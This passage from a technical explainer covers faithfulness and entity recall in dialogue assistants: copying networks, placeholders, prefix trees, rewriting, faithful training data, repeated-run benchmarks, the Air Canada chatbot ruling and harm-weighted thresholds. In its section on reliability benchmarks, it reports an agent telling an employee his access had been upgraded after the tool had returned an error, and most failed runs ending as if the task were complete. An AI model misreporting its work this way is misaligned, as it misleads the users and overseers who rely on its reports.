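Madotto and colleagues built Mem2Seq on this idea. Before it generates each word, the model scores every word of the conversation and every triple in the table, plus a marker called a sentinel. If the triple (Mill Cafe, address, 9 Mill Lane) scores highest, the model copies its last part, "9 Mill Lane". If the sentinel scores highest, the model picks a word such as "is" or "at" from its ordinary vocabulary.

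On the in-car data, Mem2Seq reached a best entity F1 of 33.4, against 19.9 for a network that could not copy and 22.7 for an older type of copying network. How the model reads the table therefore matters too.

Copying helps most with values that did not appear in training. Madotto and colleagues tested this on simulated restaurant conversations. On restaurants seen in training, the six-hop version of Mem2Seq got 97.9% of replies exactly right and a standard network got 98.8%. On unfamiliar restaurants, Mem2Seq fell to 84.5% and the standard network to 67.4%. Mem2Seq still got every reply right in only 2.3% of these conversations.

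A copied address exists, but it may belong to another cafe. The model can also select the sentinel and generate a value from its vocabulary, so it can still invent one.

### Placeholders filled by lookup

The canonical labels that Eric and colleagues used, such as "Mill Cafe address", are placeholders. The model writes the label, and a program replaces it with 9 Mill Lane. Before writing each word, the model compares the conversation with the row and column names of every table entry, then raises the scores of the labels that fit.

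With this mechanism, entity F1 rose from 30.0 to 48.0. A version that could consult the table but not look back at individual words of the conversation scored 40.9, which suggests the driver's exact words help the model choose the right entry. A system of hand-written templates, which also filled its gaps by lookup, scored 43.8.

Large language models can use placeholders without special training. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a table and asked them to write field names in place of values. A program then filled in the values. Each value linked to its source, so readers could check the finished text about 20% faster.

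Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 basketball games, and over 99.5% pointed to the intended field. A program that searched the text for values from the table and linked each one to a field was right 35–46% of the time, presumably because many fields in a basketball table contain the same number.

The researchers also tested placeholders on altered facts about 167 famous scientists. GPT-3.5 wrote an obituary from each record, and a language model answered questions using only the obituary:

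| Prompt | Method | Right answers | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | ordinary text | 69.1% | 14.1% |
| No examples | placeholders | 71.8% | 14.6% |
| Two examples | ordinary text | 79.3% | 5.5% |
| Two examples | placeholders | 78.6% | 6.8% |

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suggest that placeholders favour precision over recall, although the differences are small. It is surprising that the method did not help more, since the altered values came straight from the record. This may be because the model could still write a fact as ordinary text.

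In some tests, up to 4% of texts also had at least one placeholder that the program could not fill, so the reader saw "undefined". A placeholder can also be the wrong one for its sentence. If a sentence about Mill Cafe contains the placeholder for Harbour Cafe's address, the program fills it without an error and the reader gets the wrong address.

### Restricting the writer to rows that exist

A *prefix tree* limits which word can come next. Developers turn each row of the table into a sequence of words, and rows that begin the same way share a branch. At each step, the model can choose only a word that continues one of the branches. The probability of each permitted word becomes

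new probability = old probability / sum of the old probabilities of all permitted words

Suppose the driver has asked for a coffee shop with no traffic on the way, and the model is about to write the name:

| First word | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Bluebird | 0.40 | 0 |
| Harbour | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mill | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Corner | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The tree rules out Bluebird Cafe, which is not in the table, so the model picks Harbour Cafe. Each branch holds a whole row, so the only address the model can write is 14 Dock Street. The result contains no invention or wrong pairing, but the road to Harbour Cafe has heavy traffic, and entity recall is zero.

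If the tree held separate names and addresses instead of whole rows, the model could also pair "Mill Cafe" with the wrong address, 14 Dock Street. If no row fits the request, the tree still forces the model to name a place unless the developers add a "no match" branch.

Huang, Quan and Wang (2022), in *Autoregressive Entity Generation for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog*, used a tree of whole rows on MultiWOZ conversations. Their system first writes a row and then bases its reply on that row. In one example, a user asked for the Arbury Lodge guesthouse. The system gave the correct address, 82 Arbury Road, with the tree, but gave 52 Gilbert Road without it.

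The average gains were modest:

| Measure | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Inform rate | 80.7 | 83.6 |
| Success rate | 72.1 | 75.4 |
| Entity F1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |
| Consistency | 56.3 | 56.8 |

Consistency is the share of turns in which every entity in the user's message and the reply fits a single row. The half-point gain is smaller than the reported margin of ±0.6. The tree controls only the row the system writes first, and the model that writes the reply can still depart from it. Replies that sensibly offer several hotels also count as inconsistent.

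Entity F1 was 61 when only one row suited the user. It was 31 in the 54% of test cases where several rows suited the user but only the one in the human reply counted as correct.

The method handles only one row per turn, so it could not tell a driver about both coffee shops. It also trains the facts into the model. If Mill Cafe moves, developers can rebuild the tree in moments, but the model learned from the old table which places suit which requests.

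### Checking a draft and rewriting it

A repair can also work on the finished draft, whichever system wrote it. Jang, Son and colleagues (2024) do this with REM, described in *Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge Grounded Conversations*. A scoring model rates from 0 to 1 how well the source supports the draft. If the score is below 0.5, a second model uses the source and the draft to write a new reply. During training, this second model also learns to mark the names in the source.

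They measured entity coverage, which is close to entity recall. It counts how many of the names found in both the source and the human reply also appear in the system's reply.

| Conversations about | Coverage before | Coverage after | Support score before | Support score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks (FoCus) | 7.5% | 23.4% | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Wikipedia topics (*Wizard of Wikipedia*) | 14.2% | 14.6% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
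| Films (CMU-DoG) | 3.4% | 5.0% | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Coverage on *Wizard of Wikipedia* barely changed, perhaps because the drafts already scored well and few went to the second model. Marking the names made almost no difference on the landmark data, where coverage was 23.3% without it.

When Jang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to revise its own replies on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, coverage rose from 6.9% to 9.3% with a plain request, and to 13.3% when the prompt told it to pick out the key entities first.

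REM has several drawbacks. Replies became more repetitive, and the method did not always work on new material. On the landmark data, a version trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia* had a support score of 0.03, compared with 0.84 for one trained on landmark conversations. The second model also never receives the conversation, so it has no information about which facts the user wants. In one example, it added a question about a scene from the source to a recommendation to watch two *Avengers* films.

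#### Checking claims one at a time

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a newer version of the idea, for a system that answers medical questions from official guidelines. One model checks each claim against the guidelines, another rewrites the claims that the first rejects, and the cycle repeats until the checker rejects none. This took 1.3 rounds on average, and 96–99% of the final answers contained no claim that the checker had flagged.

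In an audit of 160 cases, the system corrected 38 of 59 real errors, weakened eight, made four worse and left most of the others unresolved. In 15 further cases, the checker rejected a correct claim and the rewriting turned it into an error. In 11 more, the system weakened a medically defensible claim because the guidelines did not support it. The study still estimates that the whole process cut the amount of hallucinated content by roughly a factor of ten.

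Rewriting less can limit such damage. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes methods that regenerate only the faulty words of an answer. In the cafe reply, only the address would change, and a program could copy the right one from the table without using a model.

This approach cannot fix an omission, because a missing address leaves no words to flag. The checker needs a list of the values the user requested so that it can add any that are missing from the draft.

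### Choosing the most faithful of several drafts

A system can write several drafts and choose among them instead of rewriting one. In *RHO (ρ)*, Ji, Liu and colleagues combined this with a change to how the model reads a knowledge graph.

Their system learns a vector, a list of numbers, for every entity and relation in the graph. When the conversation mentions the film *X-Men 2*, the system adds the film's vector and a summary of the relevant triples to the vectors of those words. It then writes several replies, and another model estimates how well the conversation and each reply together follow the supplied path through the graph. The system sends the reply with the highest estimate.

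In an example from the study, a user asks whether the assistant knows *X-Men 2*. The triples state that Bryan Singer directed both that film and *Superman Returns*. The first draft only names Singer. The second adds a release year that is not in the triples. The system picks a third, which names Singer and asks whether the user has seen *Superman Returns*. The first draft is equally faithful, so the method rewards using more of the supplied facts as well as staying faithful to them.

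Human raters judged the replies from *OpenDialKG* conversations:

| System | Faithful replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 with entity replacement | 72.7% |
| BART with entity replacement | 75.0% |
| RHO without choosing among drafts | 80.7% |
| RHO | 81.7% |

*Neural Path Hunter* repairs a draft by entity replacement, flagging doubtful names and swapping in names from the graph. Most of RHO's advantage over it came from the graph vectors. Choosing among drafts added one point and lowered BLEU from 20.6 to 19.1. Ji and colleagues attribute the lower BLEU to human replies that go beyond the supplied facts. In one conversation, the person correctly mentions that Judy Davis starred in *My Brilliant Career*, a fact missing from the triples. A system that keeps to the triples cannot match that reply. RHO's remaining failures include replies that omit some of the supplied triples or do not follow naturally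 from the user's last message.

### Training on faithful replies

Developers can also remove the unfaithful replies that a system would otherwise learn to imitate. To build *FaithDial*, Dziri and colleagues paid crowdworkers to edit 5,649 conversations from *Wizard of Wikipedia*. The workers replaced unsupported claims with supported ones, and had the assistant admit ignorance when the source did not contain the answer. They changed 84.7% of the assistant's replies. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful.

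Dziri and colleagues then trained T5, a language model, on the original and the edited conversations. They also tried contrastive training, in which the model learns to tell a faithful reply from up to eight unfaithful ones. They made many of the unfaithful replies by swapping entities or verbs in the source.

| T5's training | Unfaithful, by classifier | Unfaithful, by human raters | Cooperativeness (1–4) |
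|---|---|---|---|
| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 46.5% | 55.8% | 2.97 |
| *FaithDial* | 4.3% | 23.2% | 3.63 |
| *FaithDial*, contrastive | 1.4% | 19.9% | 3.79 |

The 1.4% figure understates the model's real error rate. It comes from a classifier trained on the same edited collection, and people found unfaithful content about 14 times as often. The improvement is large by either measure. The contrastive model also handled 83.2% of 200 unanswerable questions properly, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original conversations.

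### Models that repeat the fact and ignore the user

A model can get a good faithfulness score by restating its source, whatever the user asked. In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) suspected that *FaithDial* teaches models to do this. They edited 1,080 of its examples so that the source contained one relevant and one distracting fact. The user's last message depends on the earlier conversation in the hard version and makes sense on its own in the easy version.

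In one example, a user mentions a sister who bakes in France and asks which other country might suit her. The source gives the number of bakeries in France and in Germany. A model trained on *FaithDial* recited both figures without suggesting Germany.

Human annotators sorted replies to the hard version into seven groups. The T5 variant FLAN and one version of Llama 2 had been trained on *FaithDial*. The other models had only three examples in their prompts.

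| Reply | FLAN, trained | Llama 2 7B, trained | Llama 2 7B, prompt only | Mixtral, prompt only | ChatGPT, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% | 27% | 13% | 64% | 56% |
| Answers the user but adds unsupported facts | 0% | 0% | 37% | 14% | 13% |
| Repeats everything in the source | 49% | 35% | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Gives only the irrelevant fact | 20% | 19% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Wrongly claims not to know | 14% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
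| Combines the facts wrongly | 7% | 5% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Other serious error | 0% | 1% | 32% | 4% | 12% |

The *FaithDial* classifier found unfaithful content in only 1.9% of FLAN's replies to these questions. It also flagged 16% of the correct human replies, which often used information from the conversation.

Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that training on *FaithDial* makes models ignore the conversation. The results in the two Llama 2 columns are more mixed. Training nearly eliminated unsupported additions and serious errors, and it doubled the share of correct replies. But the trained model often repeated the source, gave the irrelevant fact or claimed not to know, which the untrained one rarely did. If replies with unsupported additions count as answers, the untrained model answered 50% of users and the trained one 27%.

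Poor memory for earlier turns also explains only part of the problem. FLAN got 23% right even on the easy version, where the last message contained everything it needed. The models had learned from sources where the whole passage was meant to be used in the reply, and the distracting fact broke that pattern.

#### Large language models and the wrong fact

*CHARPEVAL* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2025) turned the same examples into a multiple-choice test for large language models. Each question has one right reply and five wrong ones, and the model's answer is the reply it gives the highest probability. The best of 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families chose correctly about half the time, compared with 17% for random guessing.

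The models' main error was choosing the irrelevant fact from the source, much like giving the driver Harbour Cafe's address when the request was for a road without traffic. The largest Qwen model did this on 33% of the hard questions. On about 15% of them, it chose a fact that the source did not contain, such as a general description of bread when the user had asked for its ingredients.

The 50% score probably understates how well these models reply in practice. Mixtral wrote a correct reply to 64% of the hard questions in the 2024 study but chose the correct one in only 46–50% of cases in 2025. The probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its content. Scores on the easy and hard versions were nearly identical, so the test mostly measures how well a model chooses between two supplied facts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and none are closed.

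### Balancing coverage, caution and relevance

Repairs that add facts to a reply raise recall whether or not the user wants those facts, as entity prediction did on *MedDG*. REM and RHO can have the same effect, because both favor replies that use more of the source.

Pushing a model to stay close to its source can make it less helpful. Dziri and colleagues tested T5 with control codes, markers that steer it towards wording its source supports. In models trained on *FaithDial*, the codes lowered the share of unfaithful replies only from 23.2% to 20.8%, while cooperativeness fell from 3.63 to 2.55. The *FaithDial* model without the codes showed a milder form of this trade-off on TopicalChat, a dataset it was not trained on. It was unfaithful in 41.0% of replies, against 71.4% for a model trained on TopicalChat, but raters found it less cooperative and less engaging.

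Cautious checking also turns errors into omissions. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 addresses, 900 of them right, and a checker deletes any it doubts. A lenient checker deletes 50 of the 100 wrong addresses and 18 of the 900 right ones. A strict checker deletes 90 of each.

| Checker | Right address | Wrong address | No address |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Lenient | 882 | 50 | 68 |
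| Strict | 810 | 10 | 180 |

The strict checker has the lowest recall, 81%, but may still be the best choice. Suppose a wrong address is *c* times as bad as a missing one. The total harm is then 100*c* with no checker, 50*c* + 68 with the lenient one and 10*c* + 180 with the strict one, so the strict checker is best when *c* exceeds 2.8. For a driver, *c* is probably higher than that, because a driver who hears no address can ask again but may drive across town to a wrong one. For a remark about whether a cafe is quiet, *c* may be lower.

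Developers can avoid much of this trade-off when the facts come from a table. If an address in the reply may be wrong, a program can look up the right one and insert it. When the facts come from documents, the checker often has nothing to substitute and must delete or soften the claim.

### Repairs for current assistants

Few developers still build a network around one table, as Madotto and colleagues did. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes a shift from bots made for one task to general-purpose assistants based on large language models. These assistants call a database or search documents, and the results go into their prompts.

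*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends connecting a model to verified databases when its knowledge may be missing or out of date, as with market data or lending policies. Its other methods are prompts, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, and calibration, which aligns a model's confidence with its accuracy. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) adds verifying and correcting the finished response. These methods can include older ideas, since a prompt can ask for placeholders and a prefix tree can control the choice of words.

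Assistants can also check their own answers. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes agents that generate several answers and take a majority vote, or that ask themselves questions to test a draft. Voting should remove random errors, such as an occasional "8 Mill Lane", but it will not help a model that reads the wrong row every time, because the wrong answer will win the vote.

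Developers can match a repair to the failure that the tests revealed:

| Failure | Repair to try first | Side effect to check for |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup returns the wrong row | correct the query | the new query misses rows that fit |
| A requested value is missing | compare the draft with a list of requested values | details that the user did not want |
| A value is altered, as in "8 Mill Lane" | placeholders filled by lookup | placeholders that the program cannot fill |
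| A value comes from another row | a prefix tree of whole rows | replies that need two rows |
| A name is in no row | a prefix tree, or a check against the table | a forced choice when nothing fits |
| An old value comes from model memory | placeholders, or labels in place of names | values that the model still writes as ordinary text |
| A failed lookup leads to an invented result | the recovery prompt | "I couldn't find that" after a successful lookup |
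| A reply from a document adds unsupported claims | faithful training replies, or a check of each claim | repetition of the source, or correct claims made worse |

Developers should correct the lookup first, because the other repairs rely on the facts it returns. If the lookup returns the wrong cafe, a system that uses placeholders will copy that cafe's address exactly into the reply, and a checker that compares the reply with the same row will find no error.

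## From entity scores to a judgement of reliability

An entity recall of 95% means that, on requests like those in the test set, the extractor found about 95% of the expected entities in the replies. It does not mean that 95% of users got what they needed, because most users need several entities. For example, a driver who is given the right cafe but no address still doesn't know where to go.

### From one entity to a whole conversation

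If the system has recall *r* and its errors are independent, the chance that all *n* needed entities arrive is

share complete = rⁿ

| Recall | Reply that needs 4 entities | Conversation that needs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 28% |
| 95% | 81% | 54% |
| 99% | 96% | 89% |

To complete 95% of the longer conversations, the system would need a recall of 99.6%.

Errors tend to cluster within a conversation, though, which leaves more conversations without errors. Take 100 conversations that need 12 entities each. At 95% recall, 60 of the 1,200 entities are missing. If all 60 are from five conversations, the other 95 are complete, but if they are from 60 different conversations, only 40 are complete. Recall is the same in both cases, so the evaluator should also count complete conversations.

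MultiWOZ's success rate is a count of this kind. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024), a survey, points out that this rate measures only recall, so an assistant that reads out every detail it has will pass. A later variant, Success F1, also accounts for precision.

Madotto and colleagues published both kinds of score for the bAbI dialogue tasks, a set of simulated restaurant conversations. Conversations in the task that combines all the others average 18.4 system replies. The last column below shows the score expected at that length if errors were independent.

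| System | Replies right | Conversations right | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem2Seq, six hops | 97.9% | 69.6% | 68% |
| Standard network | 98.8% | 81.5% | 80% |
| Standard network with attention | 98.4% | 87.3% | 74% |
| Mem2Seq, six hops, unseen entities | 84.5% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

The network with attention got slightly fewer replies right than the one without it, but it got more entire conversations right because its errors were concentrated in fewer conversations. Ranking the two networks by correct replies would put them in the wrong order for anyone who cares about finished bookings.

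With unseen restaurants, Mem2Seq did worse than it would have if its errors were independent. Some replies in each conversation are routine, while others have to name an unfamiliar restaurant. If the errors are concentrated in the replies that name a restaurant, nearly every conversation contains at least one error.

In these figures, a reply is right only if it matches the recorded one word for word. That is reasonable for simulated conversations with fixed phrasing, but too strict for natural ones. On conversations between real people and a restaurant system, three-hop Mem2Seq had an entity F1 of 75.3 but got only 0.5% of conversations entirely right. Counting a reply as right when it contains every expected entity avoids this problem. Errors still compound over a conversation. GPT-4o filled 41% of the gaps correctly, but got every gap right in only 14% of conversations.

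### Running the same conversation many times

An assistant that gives the right address today may not give it tomorrow. Benchmarks of customer-service agents now test for this by repeating each task. The best-known family of these benchmarks began with τ-bench in 2024. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes, each task has a customer with a history and a goal, such as moving a flight, and a database that the agent can query and change. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks the final state of the database.

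The family's main score is pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. One way to estimate it is

pass^k = average over tasks of (successes / attempts)^k

Suppose one assistant always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves each task half the time. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but pass^8, the probability of solving a task on all eight attempts, is 50% for the first and 0.4% for the second.

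According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 2% on all eight. The model was therefore reliable on some tasks and inconsistent or very poor on others.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 tasks from shops, hotels, car insurance and company help desks:

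| Model | Average success | Tasks solved every time | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but a company could more easily work around GPT-6 Astra's failures. They mostly recur on the same tasks, which the company could send to a person. Kimi-K3 failed occasionally on most of the tasks, so a single test run would miss many of the tasks it sometimes fails.

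A good score in one domain is also weak evidence of good performance in another. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 68.6% of the retail tasks and 8.3% of the car-insurance tasks.

The agent's last message was a poor guide to what had happened. In 85% of the failed attempts, the agent ended the conversation normally, as if the job were done. In one, an employee named Daniel asked for an upgrade from read-only access to an internal application. The tool returned an error, but the agent told him that it had updated the access. The reply had the right person, application and access level, so its entity recall would be perfect. An evaluator can catch the false claim that the access had changed only by comparing the reply with the tool's response or the database.

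#### Banking questions answered from documents

Most of these benchmarks mix reading facts with taking actions. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a test of faithfulness. Its agents work for an invented bank whose products and rules fill 698 documents. It has 97 tasks, which need an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each.

The best agent, based on GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt. No agent solved more than 13.4% on all four attempts. When the researchers skipped the search and put the necessary documents in the prompt, the best score, by Claude Opus 4.5, rose only to 39.7%, or 26.8% on all four attempts. Finding the facts was only part of the difficulty. In about 14.5% of the failures, the agent mishandled interactions between the bank's products, for example by recommending an account for its promotional bonus when another had a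 higher base rate. In about 4%, it accepted a customer's statement without checking it, such as a claim that the bank had approved a dispute that was still under review.

Scores on these tasks have risen quickly. *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on one attempt and 20.6% on four. On the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.8 Max led in December 2026 with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). The gap between first and third is smaller than one task in 97. The set-ups also differ, so part of the rise since March may come from better search tools.

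None of these percentages measures how often an agent misstates facts, because an agent can report every rate and fee correctly and still fail by closing an account in the wrong order. The simulated customers make mistakes too, although Shi and colleagues found only 4 conversations out of 194 in which a customer's mistake could have prevented success.

An evaluator can apply the method to entity recall by running each test conversation eight times and reporting both the average and the number of conversations in which every expected entity appeared in all eight runs.

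### Whether people agree with the scores

An entity score is more useful if it rises when people judge the replies to be more accurate, but the evidence that it does is limited and mixed.

On 80 test conversations, raters in the study by Eric and colleagues scored the hand-written templates higher for correctness than the neural system, 3.96 to 3.70 out of 5. The templates nevertheless had a lower entity F1, 43.8 against 48.0. They probably lost F1 by stating true facts that the human assistant had not mentioned. The system that copied words from the conversation came last of the three on both measures.

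Eric and colleagues also had people chat with each system live, in 120 situations. This time the neural system scored higher than the templates on all three questions, with 3.36 against 3.20 for fluency, 3.43 against 3.39 for cooperativeness and 3.09 against 2.87 for humanlikeness. The copying system came last, with 2.02 for humanlikeness, although it had been the most humanlike on the test conversations. There it had a person's earlier replies to build on, while in live chat it had to continue from its own. The researchers consider the live ratings more meaningful, but the live raters did not score correctness.

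Human ratings also diverged from entity F1 in Saley and colleagues' work and in the *MedDG* study. Few studies directly correlate entity recall with human ratings across many systems.

Related measures have the same difficulty. *ChatChecker* (2025) had GPT-4o rate whole conversations and compared its ratings with people's. The rank correlation was 0.68 on a set of open-ended chats but only 0.22 to 0.27 on three sets of task-oriented conversations, with 100 conversations in each. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found a correlation of 0.79 between overall satisfaction and a new measure of the user's experience. This measure also comes from people's judgements, so it cannot replace them, and it does not test whether the facts were right.

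A low correlation does not prove that the automatic score is bad. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) notes that the metric and the person may be measuring different qualities. That is likely here, because real users often fail to notice an agent's false statements during the conversation, as Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) point out in their study of how service agents recover from confusing requests. A driver who hears a wrong address in a confident voice may give the assistant full marks.

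Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor standard for checking entity recall. A fairer comparison is to give raters the table and ask them whether each requested value is present and correct. The evaluator can then check whether ranking several systems by recall gives the same order as the raters' judgements, which is close to what the workshop's participants recommend.

### Weighting errors by the harm they do

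In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out claims after the journey. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36, and the airline refused a partial refund.

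In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments, even though the company had provided a link to the correct page. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a page or a chatbot, and that a customer has no reason to know which part is accurate.

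The chatbot's reply might well have scored high on entity recall, because it named the fare, the refund form and a deadline. The error was in a condition, "or have already travelled", which an evaluator would have had to check against the airline's page. The case shows that a chatbot's mistake can cost a company money, but not how often language models make such mistakes, because the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was.

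Some errors do far more harm than a lost fare. Suppose a pharmacy is choosing between two assistants and tests each on 100 questions about doses and 900 about opening hours. Whenever an assistant fails a dose question, it gives a wrong dose, and whenever it fails a question about opening hours, it leaves the hours out.

| | Wrong doses | Missing opening hours | Pooled recall | Harm if a wrong dose counts 50 times as much |
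|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 2 | 90 | 90.8% | 190 |
| Assistant B | 10 | 36 | 95.4% | 536 |

The harm column adds up the errors in each category, multiplied by that category's weight:

harm = Σ weight × number of errors

Assistant B has the better recall but does almost three times as much harm when a wrong dose counts as 50 times as bad as a missing opening hour. The pharmacy does not need to settle on 50, because B does more harm whenever the ratio is above 6.75, and any pharmacist would put it well above that.

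#### A threshold for each category

A weighted total still lets gains in one category offset errors in another. At a weight of 50, an assistant that supplies 100 more opening hours can give two more wrong doses and keep the same total. The pharmacy can prevent this by setting a minimum recall for each category. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) takes this approach to agents in finance, keeping the measures separate instead of combining them into one score and setting the minimum results before the test runs begin.

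The minimum can come from the number of failures that the operator is willing to accept:

minimum recall = 1 − acceptable failures / expected requests

If the assistant will answer 2,000 dose questions a month and the pharmacy will accept at most two wrong answers, the minimum is 99.9%. If it will answer 5,000 questions about opening hours and the pharmacy will accept up to 500 omissions, the minimum is 90%.

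The lower end of the confidence interval should be above the minimum. An assistant that gives 190 of 200 opening hours has an interval of 91% to 97%, so it passes. Doses need many more tests. When a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, the highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 500 dose questions is therefore compatible with an error rate of 0.6%, six times what the pharmacy will accept. Supporting a recall of 99.9% would take about 3,000 correct answers with no errors.

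Few developers will write 3,000 dose questions. The sensible alternative is to have a program insert the dose from the record, or to pass the question to a pharmacist, so that the model never generates the number. The pharmacy then has to test whether the assistant finds the right record, and the same arithmetic applies to that test. Running a few questions repeatedly does not reduce the number of questions needed, because 3,000 answers to 50 questions are not 3,000 independent tests.

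### What a report should state

A reader can judge a recall figure only if the evaluator publishes how it came about. The example entries below describe the in-car assistant.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Expected set | name of the one matching cafe and the values that the driver asked for |
| Matcher and its audited error | finds 95% of the addresses in replies; wrongly counts 5% of missing ones as present |
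| Counts and interval for each category | addresses: 52 of 80 (65%), interval 54% to 75% |
| Precision | 52 of the 61 addresses in the replies were right (85%) |
| Complete replies | every expected entity in 131 of 200 replies; in all eight runs, 96 of 200 |
| Altered facts | with perfect lookup, 170 of 200 addresses right before the change and 150 after; old address in 12 replies |
| Minimum for each category | addresses 90%, set before the test; not met |
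| Model version and date | exact name of the model, its settings and prompt, date of the run, date of the table |

The matcher's entry should also state whether it checks values or only categories. Gao and Choi scored both ways. In conversations with Google's Gemma 3, 92.1% of the details that should have been mentioned were, but only 85.1% were mentioned with the right value. Reporting the first figure as recall would hide the 7% that were mentioned with a wrong value.

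Counts are more useful than percentages because a reader can use "52 of 80" to recalculate the confidence interval and to pool the result with another test. The evaluator should also publish the errors, sorted into omissions, distortions and inventions, because 28 missing addresses need a different fix from 28 wrong ones.

The version and date are easy to leave out. The best published score on the banking tasks doubled between March and December 2026, so a figure without a date may come from a model that nobody uses any more. A company that replaces the model, edits the prompt or reorganises the table has a new system, and the old recall figure no longer applies to it. Evaluators who keep the test conversations, the matching script and the altered tables can rerun the evaluation after each change.
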